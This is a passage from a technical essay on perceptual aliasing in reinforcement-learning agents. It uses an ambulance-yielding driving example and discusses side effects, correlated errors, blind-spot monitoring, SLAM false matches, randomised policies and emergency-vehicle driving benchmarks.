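| 5 | Either action | Pull over | Avoidable by caution |
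| 25 | Either action | Either action | Harmless |

The case changes at margins of 1 and 20. In general, each action has a largest shortfall across the merged real states, and the smallest of these is the threshold between the unavoidable and avoidable cases. In the example, pulling over has the smallest, 1, so caution is enough for any margin above 1.

The losses from caution can still add up, because the margin applies only to single decisions. At a margin of 5, each unnecessary stop is acceptable, but if one large white vehicle in 100 is an ambulance, the agent makes 99 unnecessary stops for every useful one.

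Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, mention self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The cars were programmed not to hit obstacles and treated a seagull like any other obstacle. Stopping is safe in either case, but the seagulls would not move, so the cars were stuck. A car can edge towards a seagull to scare it away, and the engineers later added this knowledge.

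Giving the agent a new action can sometimes remove the need for a new feature that tells the merged situations apart. Suppose the agent could also slow down and keep to the side, which earns 0.7 with a van behind and −0.4 with an ambulance behind. Its shortfalls are 0.3 and 0.4, so it is acceptable in both situations even at a margin of 0.5. If 1% of the vehicles are ambulances, slowing down earns an average of 0.69 per encounter, compared with 0.79 for driving on. The agent wouldn't discover the benefit in a simulator without ambulances, because driving on always earns more there. Asking a human for help, as in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' system, is another such action.

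Checking merged states in pairs isn't enough to show that they all share an acceptable action. Suppose an agent can drive on, pull over or turn into a side street. With a van behind it on a normal road, driving on or pulling over is acceptable. With an ambulance behind it, pulling over or turning off is acceptable. With a van behind it on a road with no hard shoulder, driving on or turning off is acceptable. Each pair of situations shares an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. If an engineer discovers another real state behind the same observation, a blind spot that seemed avoidable through caution may therefore turn out to be unavoidable.

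The theory provides little evidence on how often merges are harmless in practice. Abel and colleagues solved each problem first and then merged only states whose values they knew to be close. They showed that many states can be merged with little or no loss in performance if one already knows the values. Simulator designers, however, choose features before anyone knows the values on a real road. Most of what they leave out, such as registration plates or the colour of the trees, probably makes no difference to driving, but nobody has measured what share of the merges in real simulators is harmless.

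### What the reward leaves out

All the guarantees so far depend on a reward function, so merging two states may be harmless for the reward the engineers wrote but harmful for something they left out.

A robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and became caught in it. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. Treating all hair as dust is harmless in a home where nobody sleeps on the floor, and it doesn't lower the reward of a robot rewarded only for picking up dirt in any home. They call such results negative side effects, meaning undesired effects that an agent's actions have in addition to the intended ones. An agent can cause them while doing its task well, as when a self-driving car that minimises travel time speeds through puddles and splashes pedestrians.

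The five rules don't protect against splashing, because it doesn't affect travel time. A dry stretch of road and a puddle give the same task reward for each action and lead to the same places, so even the strictest rule merges them. The loss bound is zero, and the agent in fact loses nothing on its task.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) studies this in a simulated driving task on a 15 by 15 grid. Driving through a cell costs 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving fast through a puddle adds a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian is nearby. If the two kinds of cost can be added together, driving fast through a puddle costs 6, or 11 near a pedestrian, compared with 2 at low speed.

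| Cell | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 2 |
| Puddle, no pedestrian | 6 | 2 |
| Puddle, pedestrian nearby | 11 | 2 |

Merging these cells is no longer harmless once the penalties count. Driving fast falls short by up to 9, while driving slowly falls short by at most 1, so the merge creates an avoidable blind spot at any margin above 1 and up to 9.

The researchers measure task performance and side effects separately, because travel time and splashed pedestrians may have no common unit. Their agent puts its task first and reduces side effects only as far as it can without worsening task performance by more than a set amount, called slack. To estimate the slack needed to avoid side effects altogether, their algorithm solves the task once normally and once with every harmful action removed, and takes the difference in performance. If the task can't be solved without those actions, the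 side effects are unavoidable.

An invented journey of 20 cells shows how a missing feature can increase the slack an agent needs. Three of the cells have puddles, one with a pedestrian nearby, and the agent can't go around them. Driving fast throughout gives a total penalty of 20. An agent that can detect puddles slows down for those three cells and gets a penalty of 23, so it needs a slack of 3. An agent that can't detect them has to drive slowly all the way to be sure of splashing nobody, so its penalty is 40 and it needs a slack of 20.

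The method also requires the agent to learn from feedback which actions are harmful. This worked well in the grid tests when the state included puddles and pedestrians. A strict supervisor's approvals and disapprovals had substantially reduced the penalties after 500 randomly chosen questions. The researchers then removed puddles and pedestrians from the state, so the agent had to learn the penalties from its speed alone. Its performance suffered because driving fast through identical-looking cells was sometimes penalised and sometimes not.

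The journey of 20 cells shows why. The penalties for driving fast all the way add up to 5 + 5 + 10 = 20, an average of 1 per cell. An agent that observes only its speed can learn this average but not where the puddles are. With a slack of 3, it can slow down in three cells, but if it picks them without regard to puddles, it avoids only 3 of the 20 on average. An agent that can detect the puddles avoids all 20 with the same slack.

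The theory of state abstraction works again once the reward includes the side effects, as its defenders can point out, but someone then has to identify those side effects before deciding which features to drop. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider it practically impossible to identify them all when designing a system. They also limit their method to side effects that are undesirable but not dangerous, because it always puts the task first. An agent that treated blocking an ambulance as a side effect would give way only if the delay fitted within its slack.

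Their other remedy changes the environment instead of the agent. A person looks at the routes the agent plans and makes small changes, such as moving a table or removing a rug that the agent would dirty by pushing a box across it. This can prevent side effects that the agent can't avoid, and it works even if the agent's features don't record the rug. Cities can't remove ambulances from the road, but they can change the infrastructure. Saisubramanian and colleagues cite proposals for traffic signs with barcodes that self-driving cars could read reliably.

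## Whether aliasing produces systematic or random errors

An agent that never yields to ambulances makes the same mistake each time, but its logs don't record ambulances, so the losses look random in them. The question is hard partly because people use "systematic" for at least five properties of an error. A fixed policy guarantees only the first property in the table, and the others depend on further conditions.

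| Property of the error | Condition that produces it | Safeguard it affects |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs whenever the hidden feature is present | The policy is fixed and has no memory | Trying again |
| It always points the same way | The hidden feature is rarer or commoner in training than on the road | Averaging |
| Every copy of the agent makes it | The copies have the same features and learned the same policy | Voting |
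| It persists over consecutive steps | The hidden feature lasts | Testing |
| It clusters in the agent's own feature space | Hidden and visible features go together, or the policy steers into the aliased states | Monitoring |

### What a fixed policy guarantees

Let h be 1 if an ambulance is present and 0 if not, so that x and h together describe the real state. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the action π(x) whatever h is, and whether that action is acceptable depends only on x and h. If driving on is unacceptable once with a large white vehicle behind and h = 1, it is unacceptable every time. Given both x and h, the chance of an error is therefore either 0 or 1. Given x alone, the only randomness in the logs comes from the traffic, so the chance of an error is the fraction of encounters in which h is 1, which is 1% here.

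The guarantee applies to the combination of x and h. If an ambulance arrives when the agent has already stopped at the kerb for another reason, the agent correctly stays where it is. The guarantee also assumes that h captures everything relevant, but an ambulance returning to its station with the siren off doesn't need other drivers to move. An engineer who knew only that ambulances cause errors might see these exceptions and conclude that the errors were partly random. A finer description of the real state would remove the exceptions.

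Memory narrows the conditions under which an agent fails but does not eliminate them. The agent that remembered sirens failed only with the one ambulance in ten that arrived silently, but it failed with every silent one.

Recurrence helps engineers because they can replay a recording of a single failure and get the same wrong action every time. A random fault might not show up again in a hundred replays.

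### Errors that point the same way

The simulator-trained agent estimates the value of driving on at +1, which is correct for vans but 21 too high for ambulances. The estimate is never too low, so the errors don't cancel out, and collecting more encounters doesn't shrink the average error of 0.21.

An agent trained on real roads would instead estimate 0.79. That estimate is 0.21 too low for every van and 20.79 too high for every ambulance, and with 99 vans to each ambulance, the errors average to zero. Both agents drive on in front of every ambulance, so both repeat the same mistake, but only the simulator-trained agent's estimate is wrong on average.

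The same thing happens to the student robot that copied its teacher by always moving 30 centimetres towards the kerb. It moves 30 centimetres too far for nine vehicles out of ten and 2.7 metres too little for the tenth, so its average error is zero even though every move is wrong.

Whether the errors are biased in one direction depends on how the training mixture differs from the mixture on the road. If engineers build a simulator with 10% ambulances, the agent's estimate for driving on falls to −1.1. On a road with 1% ambulances, that is 1.89 too low, so the bias has reversed.

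Errors in the same direction add up over a long task, while independent errors partly cancel. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of ε in the same direction at every step adds up to 20ε, but independent errors of typical size ε add up to only about 3.2ε. Abel and colleagues' loss bound for merged states uses the larger figure because it has to cover the worst case, which may be one reason their agents usually lost less than the bound allowed.

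### Copies that fail together

Engineers often protect a system against random faults by running three copies and following the majority. Suppose each copy is wrong in 1% of encounters. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies err at once, which has probability

3 · 0.01² · 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Three identical agents with the same blind spot all fail to yield to the same ambulances, so their majority vote is wrong in 1% of encounters, as often as one agent alone. If each agent still erred in 1% of encounters but independently of the others, voting would reduce the error rate by a factor of about 34.

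Training copies of the agent separately doesn't help if they can't sense ambulances, because they all learn to drive on. If they can sense ambulances but never had a reason to use the signal, the copies could react to it differently because their starting weights differ.

Even with that variety, voting may not reduce errors. Suppose ambulances make up 1% of encounters and each separately trained copy has an 80% chance of being one that drives on for them. A single copy is then wrong in 0.8% of encounters on average. A majority of three is wrong about an ambulance with probability 3 · 0.8² − 2 · 0.8³, or about 90%, so it is wrong in 0.9% of encounters. The vote does slightly worse because most copies are wrong about ambulances. If the chance were 20% instead, voting would roughly halve the error rate, from 0.2% to 0.1%. The benefit of voting depends on how often the copies are right in the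 difficult scene, which an average over all scenes hides.

Adding one copy with a siren detector has the same problem, because the two copies without one outvote it. Engineers could instead make the car pull over whenever any copy outputs that action. This would use the detector's information, but the car would also pull over for any copy's false alarm.

Shared errors also matter for a fleet. If an ambulance passes 20 cars whose drivers each independently fail to give way 1% of the time, it has an 18% chance of meeting at least one who doesn't give way. If all 20 cars run the same agent, and that agent doesn't give way to ambulances, all 20 block it.

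### Errors that come in runs

If the agent makes ten decisions a second, an ambulance that stays behind it for one second produces ten wrong decisions in a row. The long-run error rate can still be 1%, but the errors come in groups.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, divided into stretches of equal length. Each stretch independently has a 1% chance of containing the hidden feature throughout, and the agent errs whenever the feature is present.

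| Steps the hidden feature lasts | Average errors in 1,000 decisions | Standard deviation | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 0.004% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 37% |
| 100 | 10 | 31 | 90% |

The chance of no errors is 0.99 raised to the number of stretches, which is 1,000 in the first row, 100 in the second and 10 in the third. The average is the same in every row, so someone who knows only the error rate cannot tell the three cases apart.

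A tester who ignores how long hidden features last could become too confident that an agent has no blind spot. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent has no blind spot and that it has one that causes errors 1% of the time. She then watches 1,000 decisions and sees no errors. If the hidden feature lasts one step, the probability of a blind spot falls from 50% to about 0.004%. If it lasts ten steps, the probability falls only to 27%, because the 1,000 decisions are only as informative as 100 independent ones. She would learn more from 1,000 short scenes at different times and places than from one long drive.

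Errors can also do more harm when they come in runs. If errors are independent and occur at a rate of 1%, the chance of ten wrong decisions in a row from any given moment is 1 in 10²⁰. If they come from a hidden feature that lasts ten steps, ten in a row happen in 1% of encounters. An ambulance driver will barely notice a car that moves aside a tenth of a second late, but a car that never moves is a serious obstacle.

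When an aliased situation lasts several steps, an agent with memory can gather more evidence. If an ambulance stays close behind and sounds its horn for several seconds, an agent that had learned to use the evidence from each step could correct itself partway through. A memoryless agent acts only on its current observation, so it repeats the mistake until the ambulance has gone.

### Errors that cluster among visible features

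An agent can learn where its errors are likely only if they are more common in some of its own states than in others. Two things determine this: how often the agent is in agent state x, and how often the hidden feature is present when it is there. Where the learned action is wrong only when the hidden feature is present, the share of all decisions that are errors in x is

d(x) · P(h = 1 | x)

where d(x) is the fraction of decisions made in x. If the hidden feature is independent of everything visible, P(h = 1 | x) is the same everywhere, and the errors simply follow d(x).

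Suppose the agent now meets vehicles of all kinds, and 1% are ambulances. Large white vehicles make up 2% of encounters, and 45% of them are ambulances. The few remaining ambulances look like ordinary cars.

| What the agent sees behind it | Encounters out of 10,000 | Ambulances among them |
|---|---|---|
| Large white vehicle | 200 | 90 |
| Anything else | 9,800 | 10 |

An agent that always drives on makes 90% of its errors in the 2% of encounters that involve large white vehicles. If ambulances were no more common among these vehicles than among others, only 2% of its errors would occur in those encounters.

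Because the errors cluster, they can be partly remedied without a new sensor. The agent that always drives on earns an average of 0.79. If it pulls over for every large white vehicle, it earns 0.96. If it hands those encounters to a human who makes no mistakes, it earns 0.97, not counting the human's time. An agent that recognised every ambulance would earn 0.99. An agent that kept learning from road rewards would find the first remedy by itself, since the 45% chance that a large white vehicle is an ambulance is far above the 1-in-21 threshold for pulling over. The simulator-trained agent keeps driving on because it has stopped learning.

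Some of the other agent states are still blind spots, because a few ordinary-looking vehicles are ambulances too.

The policy can also concentrate errors by taking the agent to the places where they happen. Suppose ambulances appear in 10% of encounters on the road past a hospital and in 0.5% elsewhere. A driver who spends 5% of the time on the hospital road meets ambulances in about 1% of encounters. In a simulator without ambulances, the hospital road is simply a fast road, and an agent trained there might use it half the time. It would then meet ambulances in about 5% of encounters, and its average reward from driving on would fall from 0.80 to −0.10, even though the traffic on each road and the agent's reaction to a large white vehicle had stayed the same.

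Simulator training tends to encourage this kind of steering because it favours whatever scores best in the simulator, including states where the simulator's rewards are too high. The NAO robots that cut corners in the maze were probably an example, since the simulator did not penalise passing close to a wall. The Catcher agent learned to move towards every fruit, so it went straight to the spot where a bad fruit does the most damage.

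### Can an agent predict its own blind spots?

The monitoring method of Ramakrishnan and colleagues assumes that blind spots "do not occur at random" and correlate with features the agent already has. Without this assumption, a classifier trained on some agent states could not predict blind spots in others. In their 2020 paper, they also distinguish outliers, which are rare individual cases, from blind spots, which they describe as systematic regions where the training environment and the real one don't match.

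Neither game could test the assumption, because both were built to satisfy it. In Catcher, bad fruits fell only on the right half of the screen, and the fruit's horizontal position was one of the agent's three features. In Flappy Bird, only copper pipes close to the ground were dangerous, and the agent observed the height of every pipe. The games can show whether a classifier finds a pattern that exists, but not how often such patterns exist on real roads.

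The classifier's success depended heavily on how the researchers collected the labels. They used three sources:

- **Random states:** the oracle labelled states drawn at random from the whole game.
- **Demonstrations:** the oracle played the game, and the agent compared its own intended actions with the oracle's.
- **Corrections:** the agent played, and the oracle interrupted it when it was about to do something unacceptable.

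For the first two, the researchers also tried a version in which the oracle judged the agent's intended action directly. They scored the classifier with F1, which combines the share of flagged states that are blind spots with the share of blind spots that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. The table gives F1 scores in Catcher for agent states that were not in the training data.

| Source of labels | Strict oracle | Lenient oracle |
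|---|---|---|
| Random states, agent's action judged | 0.994 | 0.700 |
| Random states, actions compared | 0.993 | 0.833 |
| Demonstrations, agent's action judged | 0.453 | 0.152 |
| Demonstrations, actions compared | 0.477 | 0.274 |
| Corrections | 0.461 | 0.520 |

With random states and a strict oracle, the classifier was almost perfect. The pattern was easy to learn because nearly every state with the fruit on the right is a blind spot under a strict oracle. With demonstrations or corrections, the pattern was the same, but the classifier's score fell by half.

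A score of 0.45 is poor, since a classifier that flagged every state would score 0.67 if half the states were blind spots. The random labels had already shown that blind spots were related to visible features, so the low scores show that the agent can fail to learn this relationship from the labels that people would naturally provide.

Much of the failure comes from the oracle and the agent moving to different states. An oracle that plays well moves away from bad fruits, so its demonstrations cover states far from them. The simulator-trained agent moves towards bad fruits and reaches states that the demonstrations hardly cover. Corrections start from the agent's own behaviour, but the oracle intervenes before the agent reaches the worst states, so those states get no labels.

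The researchers' remedy for corrections relied on errors coming in runs. They estimated how the game moves from one agent state to the next, then copied each "unacceptable" label a few steps forward along the path the agent would have taken. In Catcher, this brought the agent's reward close to that of an agent that had collected its labels by running into the danger. Copying labels forward works well when the hidden feature lasts, as it does in Catcher, where a bad fruit stays bad throughout its fall.

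Demonstrations by a perfect player caused another problem. The agent always agreed with this player on the left of the screen but sometimes disagreed on the right, even where the agent's action was acceptable. The algorithm that sorted the labels had no examples with known answers, so it separated states with no disagreements from all the rest and classed many safe states as blind spots.

When Ramakrishnan and colleagues had the oracle choose at random among acceptable actions, disagreements appeared in all the safe states, but at a lower rate than in the blind spots, and the sorting became much more accurate. Random guessing would rank a random blind spot above a random safe state half the time. The final classifier did so 60% of the time after perfect demonstrations and 96% of the time after imperfect ones.

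The Flappy Bird results are one test of whether the errors clustered enough to be useful. With the lenient oracle, a monitor trained on corrections asked for help 14% of the time and scored −125, which closed 58% of the gap between never asking (−316) and always asking (13). If the losses had been spread evenly over the agent's decisions, asking 14% of the time would have closed only about 14% of the gap. The comparison is rough because one piece of advice also changes where the bird goes next.

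A monitor that misses the cluster can be worse than no monitor. The one trained on demonstrations, with the oracle judging the agent's actions, asked for help 5% of the time and scored −373, lower than an agent that never asked. The bird flew low at the start of the demonstrations, but the lenient oracle judged the agent's higher path acceptable there, so the agent didn't ask for help and flew on into the danger.

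Suppose the hidden feature had nothing to do with the visible ones, for example because bad fruits were equally likely to fall anywhere on the screen. With a strict oracle, almost every agent state would then be a blind spot. A classifier could score well by flagging every state, but the agent would have to ask for help all the time. The assumption that the features are related allows a monitor to stay silent most of the time without missing most of the errors.

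Real hidden features will vary in how much a monitor can infer about them from the features the agent sees. Ambulances come in a few sizes and colours and gather near hospitals. But an unmarked police car on an urgent call looks like any other car by design, so those features would help a monitor much less.

### False matches in robot mapping

Robots that map real buildings encounter aliasing, and their engineers have had to decide whether to treat the resulting errors as independent. In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot tracks its own movements and, when it recognises a place it has visited before, uses the match to correct the accumulated drift. If two corridors look alike, the robot may match places that are far apart.

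According to *Modeling Perceptual Aliasing in SLAM via Discrete-Continuous Graphical Models* (Lajoie, Hu and colleagues, 2018), false matches caused by aliasing tend to come in large groups that agree with one another. The robot collects its data in sequence, so if it mistakes one corridor for another, its next few views will probably match the wrong corridor too, and all these matches imply the same wrong position.

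Averaging reduces error less when the errors agree. Suppose a robot averages 20 estimates of its position, and ten of them are wrong by 30 metres. If the ten errors point in random directions, they largely cancel, and the average is typically off by about 5 metres. If they all point the same way, the average is off by 15 metres. More views of the same corridor would then only add support for the wrong position.

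Lajoie and colleagues give each match a switch that the computer can set to "accept" or "reject". Accepting a match adds a penalty that grows the worse the match fits the rest of the map, while rejecting it adds a fixed penalty. The computer looks for the map and switch settings with the lowest total penalty. To account for groups of matches that are true or false together, the researchers reduce the total slightly whenever neighbouring matches get the same setting. A match then has to fit better to be accepted if its neighbours are all rejected, and can fit worse if they are all accepted.

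The test used a simulated robot moving over a grid of 20 by 10 points, with up to half of the matches false. The version of the method that linked neighbouring matches rejected every false one, while the version that treated matches as independent accepted a few. Neither rejected a true match.

An older method, RRR, was slightly more accurate than the new method in the simulations, even though false matches that agree with one another could mislead it. RRR looks for large sets of mutually consistent matches. It perhaps did well because the separate groups of false matches disagreed with each other and with the true ones.

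On recordings from three real buildings, with 20 false matches added to each, the results varied by building. In one set, tracking of the robot's own movements was so good that every method did well. In another, the linked method had an average position error of 0.043. Vertigo, another method, had an error of 1.46 at its default settings, no better than the 1.45 from tracking alone without any matches.

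This work is better evidence for the mechanism than for how often it occurs. In the simulations, the researchers made every group of matches either all true or all false, and they themselves added the false matches to the real recordings. They based their description of what aliasing typically does on experience in the field, and the experiments show how methods perform if that description is right.

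### Turning a repeated error into an occasional one

A deterministic policy repeats its error each time it reaches the same agent state, but a randomised policy chooses among actions with set probabilities, so it may act differently the next time.

The effect is clearest in the two-state problem of Singh and colleagues, where an action that earns 1 leads to an identical-looking state in which repeating it loses 1 every time. Suppose that the agent takes action A with probability q and action B otherwise. It then spends a fraction 1 − q of its time in the state where A is right and a fraction q in the other, so its average reward per step is

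4q(1 − q) − 1

The average reward per step is −1 when q is 0 or 1, −0.64 when q is 0.1, and 0 when q is 0.5, the best possible value. At q = 0.5, the agent is wrong half the time, but each error is independent of the last. The chance of ten errors in a row from any given step is 1 in 1,024, whereas the fixed policy's errors never stop. Randomising makes the errors random instead of systematic, but it gives the agent no information about the state. An agent that could see the state would earn 1 at every step.

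An algorithm can find such a policy from experience. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested one that estimates how much better or worse than average each action is after each observation, then shifts the probabilities a little towards the better actions. On the two-state problem, it started with A at 10% and B at 90% and ended close to 50% for each.

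The corridor robot mentioned earlier shows that the best mixture of actions need not be even. On its way from an office to a printer, the robot can end up in either of two stretches of hall that look the same. It has to go east from one and west from the other. If it always goes the same way, it never reaches the printer from one of them, so its average journey is infinitely long. The best memoryless policy goes east with probability 2 − √2, about 59%, and west otherwise, so the robot often walks the wrong way but always reaches the printer eventually.

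Williams and Singh also tried a more practical problem, in which a program sends jobs to three servers. Each server is fastest at one of three types of job and can hold ten jobs at a time. The program observes only the type of the new job, so it can't tell whether a server is full. The best fixed rule sends every job to its specialist, which places 87% of jobs and loses the rest. Half of all jobs are of the first type, so their specialist fills up, but the rule keeps sending jobs there. The learned policy sent about a quarter of first-type jobs to the server that specialises in the rarest type, and it placed 95% of all jobs.

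In a grid world of 11 squares, where the agent could sense little more than the walls to its east and west, the best fixed memoryless policy earned a reward of 0.024 per step. The learned randomised policy recovered some of the reward lost to the missing information, earning 0.047, and an algorithm that used memory recovered much more, earning 0.12.

Randomising did not help in the single-decision ambulance example, where its result always fell between those of the two fixed choices. It can help if the harm comes from repeating the error. Suppose each encounter lasts up to ten steps, and 10% of the vehicles are ambulances. At every step the agent either drives on, which gives a reward of 0.1 if the vehicle is a van, or pulls over, which lets the vehicle pass and ends the encounter. The agent receives a penalty of 20 if it delays an ambulance for all ten steps, and no penalty for a shorter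 delay.

| Policy | Average reward per encounter | Ambulances delayed for all ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Always drive on | −1.1 | 100% |
| Always pull over | 0 | 0% |
| Pull over with probability 0.3 at each step | 0.15 | 3% |
| Drive on for nine steps, then pull over | 0.81 | 0% |

The randomised policy beats both fixed memoryless ones because a full delay requires ten unlucky choices in a row, which has probability 0.7¹⁰. If every step of delay carried a penalty of 2, the total for a full delay would be the same, but randomising would again fall between the two fixed rules, because shortening a delay would reduce the penalty only in proportion to the steps removed.

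The last policy in the table needs only enough memory to count to ten, and it never determines whether the vehicle is an ambulance. The agent still takes the wrong action for nine steps behind every ambulance, and those errors are as systematic as before, but the counter ends them before they cause damage.

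## Whether a more detailed simulator removes the aliasing

A counter or a randomised choice can limit the harm when an agent doesn't recognise an ambulance, but it doesn't help the agent recognise one. Adding ambulances to the simulator seems a more direct remedy. This works only if the simulator represents the ambulance, the agent's sensors register it, the rewards or demonstrations make it matter, and the agent meets it often enough to learn from it. Driving research has examples of failure at each of these points.

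### What added detail can separate

Adding one yes-or-no fact to a simulator, such as whether the vehicle behind has its siren on, splits each old state into at most two and never merges states that were separate. But a finite simulator always leaves some facts out, and it treats real situations that differ only in those facts as the same state. Randomising the values of facts already in the simulator, such as the vehicle's colour, does not add a new fact.

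A simulator needs to include only the facts that change which actions are acceptable, but its designers must already know which facts those are. They do for emergency vehicles, since CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, has a scenario in which the car must give way to one. The ambulance is therefore no longer an overlooked case, and researchers can check whether including it was enough to remove the aliasing.

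Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN-Bench*, built a whole simulation platform around emergency vehicles. They joined CARLA, which handles the cars' motion and sensors, to SUMO, which simulates traffic across a road network. Their platform has four emergency levels:

- **Level 0:** there is no emergency, and everyone follows the ordinary rules.
- **Level 1:** the emergency vehicle may pass red lights, but its siren is off and other drivers carry on as usual.
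- **Level 2:** the siren is on, and drivers in the way change lane.
- **Level 3:** drivers pull over to the edge of their lanes and wait until the emergency vehicle has passed.

Level 0 can replay the same road, traffic and route without the emergency. Researchers need this matched pair of scenes to test whether an agent distinguishes them, but the first release of the benchmark leaves Level 0 out.

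Even this simulator merges ambulances with other vehicles when object detectors are scored. CARLA provides no vehicle sub-category for the labels used in scoring, so Zhu and colleagues label every vehicle "Car", and a detector that finds an ambulance but mistakes it for a van is scored as correct. The recordings also come from sensors on the emergency vehicle, not on the cars that have to yield. The siren changes how the simulated drivers behave, but the data contain no sound because the sensors don't include a microphone. Zhu and colleagues plan to add separate labels for emergency vehicles.

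They also used the platform to test five existing vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models had to classify 105 videos as normal traffic, a near miss or a collision. The most accurate was right 70% of the time, but its published scores are consistent with answering "normal" for every video, even though the simulator had separated the three kinds of scene.

Seven models that predict where vehicles will go had larger average errors than a baseline that assumes each vehicle keeps its current velocity. Over five seconds, the best model was off by an average of 1.88 metres, compared with 1.44 metres for the baseline. Zhu and colleagues warn that the gap may reflect differences in the models' training data as well as the presence of an emergency vehicle.

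### Yielding in driving tests

Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in CARLA, tests whether a system can drive short routes without an infraction. *VECTOR-Drive* (2026) reports that it has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenarios. The benchmark scores five abilities, including "Give Way". *Judge, Then Drive* (2026) names two scenarios that represent this ability, one in which oncoming traffic cuts into the car's lane and one in which an emergency vehicle needs to pass.

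If these are the only two, the score is based on ten routes, which is consistent with systems that report a single run scoring in multiples of ten. A system that handled all the oncoming traffic but never yielded to an emergency vehicle would score 50%.

In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) compared twelve systems, including two versions of their own system, BevAD. The table shows nine of the twelve.

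| System | Cameras | Give Way score |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | Six | 10% |
| VAD | Six | 20% |
| Orion | Six | 30% |
| HiP-AD | Six | 40% |
| TF++ | One, plus a laser scanner | 40% |
| BridgeDrive | One, plus a laser scanner | 50% |
| SimLingo | One | 53% |
| BevAD-S | Six | 47% |
| BevAD-M | Six | 77% |

None of the one-camera systems scored much above 50%, as one would expect if they handled oncoming traffic but not emergency vehicles. The published scores combine the two scenarios, so they can't confirm this. Extra cameras alone were not enough, since four systems with six cameras scored 40% or less. Holtz and colleagues say that earlier systems failed to yield to an emergency vehicle coming from behind either because they had no rear view, as with SimLingo, or because they had too little training data, as with HiP-AD.

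The two versions of BevAD allow a cleaner comparison because they share a design and a set of cameras. BevAD-S trained on the same routes as SimLingo. BevAD-M trained on those routes plus generated ones spread evenly over the scenarios. BevAD-M learned to get out of an emergency vehicle's way on a motorway by merging into slower traffic, but BevAD-S did not.

The scores are averages over three random seeds, to allow for chance variation in the simulator, so BevAD-M succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts. Even if it handled the oncoming traffic all 15 times, it must have yielded to the emergency vehicle in at least eight of the other 15. BevAD-S succeeded in 14 of 30 attempts, so it may never have yielded. The simulator already contained emergency vehicles, and the cameras already covered the rear, so neither needed more detail. BevAD-M did better because it learned from more examples, and more varied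 ones.

Holtz and colleagues also found that too much detail inside the agent can make it drive worse. BevAD turns its camera images into a top-down map of the surroundings, which a planner uses to choose a path and speed. An early version completed 36% of the routes successfully when the planner received the full map of 100 by 100 cells. Success rose to 57% when the researchers cropped the sides and compressed the rest to 25 by 15 cells, but fell to 41% at 20 by 12.

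They suspect that the planner with the full map relied on landmarks it had memorised in training. The usual offline measure, the distance between the planned path and the expert's, was almost the same for the full map and the best compressed one.

Memory may matter too. *DriveMind* (2026) reports that a Give Way score rose from 30% to 70% when the system tracked beliefs about its surroundings, and argues that this tracking helps most when the car must infer what other road users intend. The gain would fit the account in which history reveals a hidden state, but it amounts to four routes out of ten. Small differences in this score mean little. For example, *Scene-Adaptive VLA* (2026) reports 50% for a more efficient variant of SimLingo and 53% for the original, a difference of a third of a route.

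### An ambulance behind a front camera

Even if a simulator reproduced the real world exactly, the agent state would be only what the car's sensors record. A road with an ambulance behind the car looks the same to a front camera as an empty road, so the impossibility argument for memoryless agents would still apply.

A variation on the running example separates the effect of the simulator from the effect of the sensors. Half of the large white vehicles now come from ahead and half from behind, and 1% of each group are ambulances. The table gives the average reward per encounter on the road.

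| Sensors | Trained without ambulances | Trained in a perfect simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Cameras all round | 0.79 | 0.99 |

Better cameras alone don't help, because the agent never had a reason to use what they recorded. The perfect simulator alone recovers half the loss, since the agent learns to yield to ambulances ahead of it but keeps driving in front of those behind. Engineers would also learn from the −20 penalties in the simulator that they need to fit a rear camera.

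*SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that won the 2024 CARLA challenge using only a front camera view, its speed and its route. Like every system in the Give Way table, it learned by copying an expert program that drives with access to the simulator's own data. As in teacher–student training, the expert can react to an ambulance outside the student's camera view.

*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) reduced this mismatch by taking information away from the expert. The modified expert ignores moving road users outside the student's camera view, such as a pedestrian behind the car. It also drives more cautiously where the student would be less certain of its surroundings. For example, it slows down at night and in heavy rain, and it brakes for a nearby hazard even if calculations from the exact speeds predict no collision.

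Nguyen and colleagues trained the same student design separately on demonstrations from the old expert and the new one. They measured its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. With the new demonstrations, the score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a set of longer routes and from 83.6 to 84.9 on Bench2Drive. The new expert drove about as well as the old one. They changed both what the expert could perceive and how cautiously it drove, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of visibility alone.

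When an ambulance is behind a car that has only a front camera, this method makes the demonstrations consistent but leaves the blind spot. An expert that followed the rule strictly would keep driving, and the student would learn to do the same.

Average scores give developers little reason to add a rear view. Nguyen and colleagues compared two versions of their student model, TFv6, both with a laser scanner and radar. One had cameras all round, and the other had cameras that covered only 140° to the front. The version with all-round cameras succeeded on 84.3% of Bench2Drive routes and the front-only version on 82.1%, but the front-only version did slightly better on the longer routes. Both differences were within the variation between training runs.

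Five emergency-vehicle routes make up only 2.3% of Bench2Drive, so a system could fail all of them and still succeed on the other 97.7%. The strongest version of TFv6 has a driving score of 95.2, but *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the model only 40% for Give Way. Adding a method that rates possible speeds for safety raised the Give Way score to 50%, or one more route in ten.

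### School buses on real roads

Official records from 2025 and 2026 describe driverless cars that passed stopped school buses. A driver has to respond differently to a bus that is picking up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, than to the same bus in ordinary traffic. An agent that treated both situations as the same state would fail as the simulator-trained driver does with ambulances.

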